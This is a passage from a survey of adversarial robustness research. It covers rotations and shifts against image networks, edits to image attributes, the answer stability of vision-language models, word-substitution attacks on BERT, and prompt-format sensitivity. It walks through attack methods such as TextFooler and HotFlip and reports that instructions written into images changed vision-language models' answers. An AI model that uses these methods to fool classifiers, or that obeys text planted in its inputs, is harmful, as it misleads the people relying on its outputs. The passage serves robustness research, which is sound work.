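Grid search did by far the most damage on all three collections. The true worst-case figures may be lower still, because the grid's angles are 2 degrees apart and a network can fail between them. (Formal proofs over whole ranges of rotation, which a later section covers, aim to close this gap.)

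A failure on the grid proves that at least one setting makes the network misclassify that image, but not how often a camera would produce that setting. The 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore not an estimate of accuracy in use. The same network got 61% right under one random transformation, and even in that test every tilt up to 30 degrees was equally likely, although most people hold a camera nearly level. Estimating the error rate in use would require knowing how often each tilt and shift occurs.

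Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because part of the object was missing. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and training new networks on these images. Grid search still cut accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet, which means lost content can't be the main cause.

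On MNIST, rotating and shifting digits together does much more harm than doing either separately. Accuracy was 89.80% when the grid contained only shifts and 70.98% when it contained only rotations. At most 39% of the digits therefore failed under one or the other, and at least 61% withstood both separately, but only 26% withstood every combination. This means at least a third of the digits failed only when rotated and shifted at once, and a tester who checked the two changes separately would have missed them. On CIFAR-10, rotation alone caused most of the drop in accuracy, cutting it to 24.71%, compared with 66.17% for shifts alone.

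### Why the gradient is a poor guide

Gradient search is the standard, reliable way to find harmful pixel noise, but it did badly on rotations and shifts. Even with full access to the network and 200 steps, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only about as much as a single random transformation. Trying ten random transformations per image lowered accuracy far more.

The method is sound in principle. When a rotation moves a pixel to a position between grid points, the program computes a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels, so the loss changes smoothly with the angle and the method can follow its slope.

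A search that moves in small steps can miss the rotation and shift that raise the loss most. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift for a few random images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss for a photograph of a dog rises to 0.4 at a tilt of 5 degrees, falls again, and then reaches 2.5 at 22 degrees, where the network predicts "cat". A search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 5 and stops there, because any small step would lower the loss. On MNIST they found fewer peaks but large flat areas, with almost no slope for a search to follow.

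The rotation angles that fool a network are scattered in the same way. For many ImageNet photographs, Engstrom and colleagues found several ranges of angles that caused errors, separated by ranges that didn't. So a network may classify a photograph correctly when it is rotated by 10 or 20 degrees but misclassify it at 15.

The loss also has many peaks under pixel noise, but in earlier experiments they were all about equally high, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. The number of dimensions probably contributes to the difference. An attacker who controls 784 pixels can nearly always find some combination of changes that still raises the loss, while a search over only an angle and two shifts can easily get stuck at a low peak.

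Having only three numbers to choose also makes grid search practical. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) added shear, which slants an image, and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. Trying five values for each of these three new numbers would enlarge the grid from 775 to 96,875 versions per image.

He therefore used evolution strategies, which need no gradient. The simplest keeps the most harmful transformation found so far and tries a random variation on it. If the variation is at least as harmful, the program adopts it and multiplies the typical size of its next variation by 1.5. Otherwise, it reduces that size by about 10%. After roughly five reductions the size returns to its starting value, which helps the search escape a poor local maximum. A transformation that causes an error always counts as more harmful than one that only raises the loss.

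### Random augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. When Engstrom and colleagues did this within the same limits as the attack, accuracy under grid search rose from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by ten points. The ImageNet network was more accurate on randomly transformed photographs (68.60%) than on unaltered ones (65.96%), probably because it had seen so few unaltered ones in training.

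Worst-of-10 training applies the search to the training images. For each image, the program draws ten random transformations, runs the network on all ten results, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search to 52.76% without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. A later section covers *Invariance-inducing regularization* along with other methods of training on worst-case transformations.

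Voting doesn't change the network. The program makes several copies of each input image, randomly rotates each copy by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5% of the image's size, and outputs the most common prediction. If the original is at an angle that causes a wrong prediction, most of the copies probably won't be.

| ImageNet network | Unaltered photographs | Grid search | Grid search, with voting |
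|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.96% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random augmentation up to 30 degrees | 65.96% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Random augmentation up to 40 degrees | 66.19% | 33.86% | 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10 training up to 30 degrees | 76.14% | 52.76% | 56.45% |

Engstrom and colleagues summarise their ImageNet results as 56% for worst-of-10 training against 34% for random augmentation, but only the first network uses voting. The figures are 56% and 47% when both networks use voting, and 53% and 34% when neither does. Worst-of-10 training is clearly better either way, but part of the 22-point gap comes from the vote.

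Voting can also reduce accuracy. It lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 80%, because the network had to classify tilted copies of images it would have classified correctly upright. On MNIST, it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy under grid search from 26% to 19%. Voting works best with a network that is already robust to rotation. Combining it with worst-of-10 training gave 98% accuracy under grid search on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

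Engstrom and colleagues repeated some of the CIFAR-10 tests, filling the empty corners with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. A network trained on random transformations with black corners got 60% right under grid search with black corners but only 41% with mirrored ones. Training with mirrored corners gave 54% on mirrored corners and 41% on black ones. The angles and shifts were the same, so the networks had partly learned to cope with one way of drawing a rotated image. Alternating between the two fillings in training gave 57% and 53%.

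### Pixel noise and spatial change

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether resistance to pixel noise protects a network against rotation, and found that it doesn't. On MNIST, a network adversarially trained against pixel noise classified 1.20% of images correctly under grid search, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network got 6.02% right and the ordinary one 2.80%, but adversarial training had also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 percentage points. Combining pixel noise with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

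Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, make the stronger claim that improving robustness to either rotation or pixel noise reduces robustness to the other. They used random rather than worst-case rotations and measured the share of test images whose prediction stayed the same. As they widened the range of rotations in training, the networks' predictions changed less under rotation, but the networks became easier to fool with pixel noise. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees, robustness to noise fell by more than 50% when the noise could change each pixel by at most 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white. Conversely, adversarial training with larger noise limits made predictions change more under rotation.

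The pattern held on four image collections, for networks designed to be partly insensitive to rotation, and with a second method of adversarial training. When networks were trained first on shifts and then on pixel noise, the second stage undid much of what the first had gained. One possible reason, reported by Kamath and colleagues, is that the average distance from an image to the decision boundary shrank as networks became steadier under rotation and shifts, so less noise was needed to change a prediction.

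They also offer a proof that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple model. Each input has one special number, which matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and d other numbers that each carry a faint trace of the label. A rotation moves the d numbers around and leaves the special one in place. Noise of at most 4/√d per number is enough to make the traces of one class look exactly like those of the other. If a classifier's accuracy under all such noise is at least 1 − η, the theorem limits its accuracy under random rotation to at most

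1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p)),

where m/d is the size of one rotation step as a fraction of a full turn. For half turns, with p close to 1/2 and η close to 0, the limit is 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

But no classifier can be in that position. Once the noise has swapped the traces, only the special number is still evidence for the right class, so accuracy under attack can't exceed p. If p is close to 1/2, η can't be close to 0. A classifier that uses only the special number is right with probability p under both noise and rotation, since neither can reverse that number's sign when d is large. With p = 0.9, it would score 90% on both. So the theorem doesn't establish that the two kinds of robustness must conflict. The experiments are better evidence, and they show a conflict for particular training methods.

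### Colour, material and pose

Other researchers have tested changes other than rotations and shifts of the whole image. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) studied changes in colour, and Alcorn and colleagues (2019) studied the pose of the object. Pose is harder to vary than the angle of a picture because turning a bus to face the camera reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show. The tester therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the bus or a program that can generate the missing parts.

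*AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) uses generative models to produce new views of an object from a single photograph, and searches for the views on which vision-language models do worst. (A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question about the image, and answers in words.) Such a search can easily pick images in which the generator has distorted the object, and these would fool most models and many people. A second model therefore scores how natural each image looks, and the search has to keep that score high. The study reports that the resulting views can severely reduce performance across several models and tasks.

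Generative models can also edit only one property of an object. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, used such edits to test 13 segmentation models, which classify each pixel rather than the whole image. A vision-language model first describes a photograph, for example as "a photo of a white horse on the grass". A language model then changes one attribute in the description, and an image generator redraws the photograph to match. The generator has to stay within the horse's outline, so the original pixel labels still apply.

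The score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union. This is the area where prediction and label overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes. The table gives the average score of the 13 models, in per cent, on edited versions of two standard datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff.

| Edit | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
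| None (the generator redraws the image unchanged) | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| Colour of the object | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| Weather | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| Style, such as a painting or sketch | 76.15 | 35.59 |
| Material of the object | 60.04 | 39.15 |

The row without an edit serves as a control. Redrawing a photograph lowered the score by about one point, so the image generator's own traces explain little of the larger drops. Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to changes of material. Their averages support this on Pascal VOC, but on COCO-Stuff changes of style and weather each caused larger drops.

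Some of the 23-point drop in the material test may come from edits that changed the correct answer. The edits turn objects into metal, wood or stone but keep the original label, so a horse made of stone is still labeled "horse", though many people would call it a statue.

Shrinking or moving an object had smaller effects, lowering scores by an average of 1 to 4 points. Standard augmentation gave mixed results. AugMix, which blends several random distortions of each training image, raised one model's score on unedited Pascal VOC images from 87.52 to 91.58 but lowered its score under material changes from 61.52 to 56.79. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, made the same model better at segmenting objects that had moved.

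The 13 models' scores describe average performance, because Yin and colleagues did not choose the edits to fool any of them. Searching through many edits of each photograph would have produced lower scores. Their filter probably also raises the scores. It excludes pixels on which a reference model's loss is more than twice, or less than half, the usual loss for that class. This removes botched edits, but it can also remove real failures.

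### Current vision and vision-language models

Much of this evidence comes from networks that are now old, but newer models, which learn from far more images, are still sensitive to small changes. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel change, chosen without any search, fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that moving an image by one pixel significantly changed how OpenCLIP or DINOv2, two large general-purpose vision models, represented it for about 40% of test images. A changed representation may not lead to a wrong answer, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

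Shifman and Weiss also tested networks designed to withstand cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, new scenery comes into view instead. One-pixel shifts of this realistic kind still fooled the networks 11% of the time, another case in which protection against one change did not guarantee protection against a similar one.

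Two groups have measured how often small changes alter the answers of vision-language models. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked questions with a small, fixed set of possible answers and applied the same 27 changes to every image. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when they asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after they shifted the picture two pixels left. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested newer open models with a similar set of changes.

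For each kind of change, the table gives the share of altered images that received a different answer and the share of original images whose answer changed at least once. Shifts were up to 16 pixels, and rotations were 30 degrees in either direction. The first three rows come from Rosenfeld and colleagues, and the last comes from Wani and colleagues, who used a different set of questions.

| Model | Shifts: each change / at least once | Rotations: each change / at least once |
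|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% / 17% | 8% / 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% / 19% | 8% / 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% / 17% | 8% / 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% / 17% | 12% / 17% |

The rates are very similar across the four models, although the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash come from only 560 images, and both models have since been superseded. Failures also cluster in the same images, as they did on MNIST. Each image was tested with eight shifts, so if each shift had independently changed 6% of the answers, 39% of the images would have been affected at least once. The actual figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 17%.

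These figures count changed answers, which is the weaker test that needs no labels. Wani and colleagues also recorded whether each change helped or hurt. Across 27,944 shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times. Only the changes from right to wrong are adversarial augmentations, and they make up 4% of the cases in which the model was originally right. The two kinds of change nearly cancel out, so the shifts lowered average accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. Rotation was more harmful, turning 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right among 6,986 images.

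*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and found that rotation, shifts and horizontal flips caused little or no loss of accuracy. However, it used only one version of each rotation and shift, and it reported average accuracy. Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so this result doesn't rule out a much lower worst-case accuracy.

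Both groups also placed text on the images. Phrases such as an instruction to answer "no" changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of images. This failure differs from losing track of an object after a shift. To separate the causes, Wani and colleagues placed three kinds of box on the images. Boxes that stated an answer changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, boxes of random letters changed 6.4% and empty boxes changed 4.3%. Most of the effect therefore came from the model treating the text as an instruction. Totals that include these boxes, such as the 37.6% of images for which some change altered Qwen3-VL-2B's answer, overstate the model's sensitivity to harmless changes.

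In the tests by Wani and colleagues, larger models were more accurate but no steadier. Accuracy rose from 61.7% for the Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters to 65.4% for the one with 4 billion, while the share of images with at least one changed answer rose from 37.6% to 47.6%. For Gemma-3, going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 47% to 53% and the share of unstable images from 47.1% to 67.1%. These shares include answers changed by the text boxes, and larger models may be better at following written instructions. The steadiest model, a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, was right only 33% of the time, so steadiness alone does not show that a model performs well.

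Rotation is a difficult test for these models partly because it can change the correct answer. The answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may change when the picture is turned on its side, whereas the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model sort the questions into these two groups, then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the first group changed more often, as they should, but many in the second group changed too.

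Large rotations also reduce the performance of models that only process images. *What DINO saw* (2026) measured how well a simple classifier could segment photographs from DINOv2's internal features. Rotating the photograph by 90 degrees lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.456, even though the test rotated the features back before using them. Shifting the photograph so that pixels wrapped around from one edge to the other barely changed the score, which was 0.760.

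Familiarity may account for some of these differences. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on characters at different sizes. The models were almost perfect on printed and handwritten English but substantially worse on Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, most of them unfamiliar. A general rule that size doesn't matter should have worked for any alphabet. The study concludes that the models rely on recognising the character as a shortcut. In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the part that processes the image seemed to retain the information needed to handle rotation, but that information was lost in the language part.

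Unstable answers can help predict errors. In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' test sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change. Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the stability of small open models, which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would get right. The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with 92% precision, while using Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same precision. However, the models differ in which images they fail on, as the correlation between any two open models' patterns of stability was between 0.11 and 0.35.

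## Experiments on text classifiers and language models

Edits to text are discrete, so a search has to jump from one candidate text to another. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that adding a single word can reverse the meaning, as "not" does, or make no difference to the task.

Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a kid with a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the conclusion therefore changes the correct answer, though the same edit would rarely change whether a film review is positive.

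### The four parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks from four kinds of component: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. One example uses TextFooler, an attack designed by Jin and colleagues, against a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifier gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 99% probability of being positive.

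In this example, the attack succeeds if the model outputs anything other than "positive". Other attacks succeed only if the model outputs a particular wrong class, or a translation that shares no words with the original translation.

The transformation generates possible edits without evaluating them. TextFooler uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar meanings, and selects up to 50 of the nearest words as possible replacements. For "perfect", these might include "spotless", "flawless" and "perfection".

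TextFooler requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, which rules out "perfection", and it never replaces very common words such as "by" and "the". A separate model also converts the old and new sentences into lists of numbers, and TextFooler rejects the new sentence if the lists are too far apart.

The search method determines which edits to try and in what order. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Suppose deleting "perfect" lowers the probability of "positive" from 99% to 55%, while deleting "performance" or "actor" lowers it by only two points. TextFooler then starts with "perfect" and runs the classifier on every replacement that meets the constraints. If several flip the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the replacement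 that lowers confidence the most and moves on to the next word. In this example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" was enough, and the classifier rated "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence.

TextFooler saves a lot of computation by working through one word at a time. With 50 replacements for each of three words, there are 51³, or about 133,000, possible sentences, and TextFooler tries at most 150 of them after the initial deletions. But it can miss a combination of words that would have worked.

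The constraints on an attack can affect its success rate as much as the classifier does. One attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and vary edits, originally succeeded 97% of the time against a classifier of film reviews. When Morris and colleagues ran a version with stricter fluency checks against their own classifier of the same type, it succeeded 73% of the time. They had expected the stricter checks to lower the rate.

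### Attacks on earlier classifiers

The main designs date from 2017 to 2020. The classifiers they fooled are now obsolete, but tests of current language models use many of the same edits.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, adapted the gradient to discrete text. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one place to another, so the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method gives

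estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾,

where the two terms are the slopes of the loss J at the places for b and a. One gradient calculation yields this estimate for every possible swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, there are 13,800 swaps, and a simpler search would have to run the classifier on each. HotFlip makes the most promising swaps, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the ten best partly edited texts at each step.

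Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto's hundredth birthday changed the network's prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). HotFlip changed about 4% of the characters on average, and it could make the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than nine articles in ten. To avoid turning one word into another, the researchers allowed a change only if the result was not a known word. They found that a single wrong character can make the network represent a word more like other words than like the original. For the misspelling "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

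Whole words were much harder to replace. HotFlip required each replacement to be a close synonym of the same part of speech and allowed only one or two replacements per sentence. With these limits, it flipped a sentiment classifier's prediction on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had got right.

TextFooler accepts looser synonyms and can change more words, and it lowered accuracy far more. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about three words in a typical twenty-word review. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace the same proportion of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from finding the words the classifier relied on. Removing the check on sentence similarity lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

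These edits often fooled only the model they were made for. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a simpler network, close to its 90.9% accuracy on unaltered reviews. The edits transferred better in textual entailment, where BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% on the original sentences to between 59% and 68% on those altered to fool other models.

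The 11.5% accuracy overstates BERT's weakness if the word replacements changed the correct answers. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of the word-replacement attacks they analysed changed the text's meaning. The next section covers this dispute.

### Rules and invariance tests

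Searching for a different edit for each sentence produces a long list of unrelated failures. To avoid this, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced replacement rules in 2018 that apply to many sentences. Their program generates paraphrases by translating sentences into other languages and back, then turns the paraphrases that change the prediction into rules. From these it selects a small set that preserves meaning, causes many errors and contains little repetition. The table shows, for some of the rules, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

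| Task | Rule | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Add a second question mark | 3% |
| Questions about a text | Shorten "What is" and similar phrases to "What's" | 2% |
| Questions about an image | Replace "What" with "Which" before a noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about an image | Replace "color" with "colour" | 2.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Replace "is" with "was" | 4% |
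| Sentiment of film reviews | Replace "movie" with "film" | 2% |

A model that correctly gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with two question marks. Some failures reflect gaps in the training data. The training set for the image questions had no questions beginning with "Which", and the trouble with "colour" probably arose because the set used American spelling. Such gaps are comparatively easy to fix by retraining, as a later section explains.

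The percentages are low because each rule makes the same change everywhere. A search can flip more predictions because it chooses a paraphrase for each input. When people picked the best of the program's top five suggestions, they obtained a valid adversarial rewording in 33% of trials on sentiment and 45% on questions about images. People who wrote their own rewordings did so in 25% and 34% of trials.

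In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing tool based on ideas from software engineering. Its invariance tests count the predictions that change under edits that should not change the answer, so they need no labels. The table shows failure rates on tweets about airlines for three commercial sentiment services, tested in November 2019, and for BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

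| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a random web address or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

CheckList tests sentiment classifiers by swapping place names in tweets, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a request for a new flight route. These swaps shouldn't affect the sentiment, but they changed a fifth of the predictions by Google's model. BERT looks much more robust in this test than under TextFooler, mainly because CheckList doesn't search for the edits most likely to change a prediction.

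### Prompt format and answer order

A language model can handle many tasks without separate training because the user describes the task in a prompt, which can also include a few solved examples. Testers can therefore change the prompt's layout or instructions without changing the question.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that small changes in prompt format could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They measured the largest gap on LLaMA-2-13B with solved examples in the prompt. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a comparison based on a single format can favour one model by accident.

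Some of this sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers. A program may search the output for a fixed pattern, or compare the model's probabilities for the answer options without letting it write an answer. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in a different form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and also had a language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

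Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. That is convincing for average accuracy, but individual answers were less stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, the template affected whether the model was right. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Gains and losses can cancel in the average, as they did for the vision-language models that answered questions about shifted images. In these tests, the model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

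Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is another simple test, because the correct answer stays the same. The tester has to compare the content of the chosen options, since the correct one may move from A to C, and leave out questions with options such as "both A and B". *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes changes in a model's answer to uncertainty between the leading options combined with a bias toward certain positions. Suppose a model gives "oxygen" a probability of 45% and "nitrogen" 40%, and an option gains ten percentage points when it is listed first. The model will then choose whichever of the two comes first. If it had given "oxygen" 90%, the same bias would not change its answer.

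A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the options' letters as well as their order. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separates the two effects by changing only the symbols that mark the options, only the order of the contents, or both. Testing a single reordering reveals little about the worst case, since four options can appear in 24 orders and the model may fail in only one.

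### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, into templates and fills them with new values. This tests whether a model can solve other problems of the same kind. It doesn't test label-preserving changes, because changing a number usually changes the correct answer.

A second test in the same study, GSM-NoOp, does keep the answer, because the clause it adds to each problem seems relevant but doesn't affect the calculation. Suppose Mara buys 12 apples and eats 3, and the problem adds that five of the apples were green. She still has 9 left, but a model that subtracts the five will answer 4. *GSM-Symbolic* reports large drops in accuracy on such problems, with larger drops for newer models than for older ones. The models tended to turn the added statement into an arithmetic operation. When the prompt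 included eight solved versions of the same question, some models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better than stronger ones.

An added clause also makes the problem longer and often introduces another number, and either might cause errors by itself. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for this with a filler clause of similar length that contains the same number but gives no reason to calculate with it. In Mara's problem, the filler might mention that she shops at stall 5. If accuracy is lower with the green apples than with the stall, the cause must be how the model interprets the clause. In another control, padding the problem with harmless text lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when the model answered directly and 1.6 points when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that length has little effect.

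The clause must also be irrelevant to a careful reader. If it said that five of the apples were rotten, some people would leave them out of the count. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) checks that every edited problem keeps the original numbers and the correct answer, and uses a language model to check that any inserted text is irrelevant. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reduces the risk of changing the answer by editing only names or the way a number appears, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It built 677 pairs of original and edited problems and discarded any in which the edit made the problem ambiguous. Its definition of a flip matches that of an adversarial augmentation.

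### Whether newer models are steadier

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different sizes and ages on the same prompt edits, which leave the right answer unchanged. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Word-level edits include typing errors, joined or split words and missing common words. The table shows how far each model's accuracy fell under the most harmful edit of each kind, in percentage points averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

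| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The two commercial models are far less sensitive to padding than the small Llama model. Sensitivity to typing errors and similar damage hardly differs between the models, and GPT-5 lost about as much accuracy from such damage as Llama 3.1 8B. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the edited questions, mostly with a language model as judge, and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. Missing information therefore can't explain the drops.

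The paraphrase results need more caution. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. A person's awkward rewording could lower scores more. GPT-5 ran in a setting that allows very little reasoning before it answers, so its losses may overstate its sensitivity when it has time to reason. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models.

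Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem more robust in some tests but can still fail. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which they did better than other models but remained vulnerable to certain changes, including one that turned the task into a story or an adventure. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had a program paraphrase one sentence in each of 919 medical questions, the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.1% of them.

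Some of the improvement probably comes from greater ability. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that models become steadier on a task as they get better at it. This fits the explanation of option order above, since a small change to the input rarely changes a confident answer. The paper also finds that different kinds of edit have largely equivalent effects, as if each added noise. The *Brittlebench* results don't support that as a general rule, because word-level edits harmed every model in the table much more than paraphrases did.

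### How much of a flip is chance

Language models often choose each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities they calculate. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a tester runs each original prompt and its reworded version only once, some of the apparent flips would have occurred without the rewording.

Let q be the probability that the model answers a question correctly when it receives the unchanged prompt. In two independent runs of that prompt, the probability of a right answer followed by a wrong one is

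q(1 − q).

If q is 0.9 for every question, 9% of the questions will appear to flip even when the wording stays the same. The problem gets worse in a worst-of-k search. The model would answer only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the questions correctly in all ten runs of the unchanged prompt, so a tester who tried ten harmless rewordings could report failures on 65% of questions even if the rewordings had no effect. A fair control has to run the original prompt as many times as the tester runs reworded versions.

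*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It tests vision-language reward models, which score a robot's progress on an instruction from images of the robot at work. The study selected 300 pairs of a robot's recorded actions and an instruction, and ran each pair ten times unchanged. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated runs and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. If the variances from chance and wording add, chance accounts for (0.09/0.52)², or about 3%, of the variance across paraphrases, and wording accounts for the rest.

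That percentage may not apply to a model that writes a long chain of reasoning, where one random choice can affect everything that follows. *ReJump* (2025) proposes a ratio that testers can calculate for any model or score:

prompt sensitivity = standard deviation across prompts / standard deviation across random seeds.

A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices in a run. A ratio near 1 means that changing the wording moves the score about as much as rerunning the same prompt with a different seed. *ReJump* uses only three prompts and three seeds, and a standard deviation estimated from three values is imprecise, so a ratio of 1.5 or 2 could easily be due to chance.

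Another approach removes the randomness by always taking the most probable next word (greedy decoding). *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) does this for several paraphrases of a question and measures the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If eight of ten paraphrases produce the answer "1912", the score is 0.8. But providers of commercial models do not always guarantee identical output for identical prompts, so some randomness may remain.

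Greedy decoding can also make a model look certain when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 51% and C 49%. It will answer B every time, and a rewording that shifts two points from B to C will make it answer C every time. Random sampling would show that the two answers were nearly tied both before and after the rewording. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the full probabilities for this reason. The flip rate counts this two-point shift but not a fall from 95% to 85%, because the larger fall doesn't change the answer.

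*Brittlebench* leaves the role of chance open. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in whether answers are right into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from changes within the same question:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

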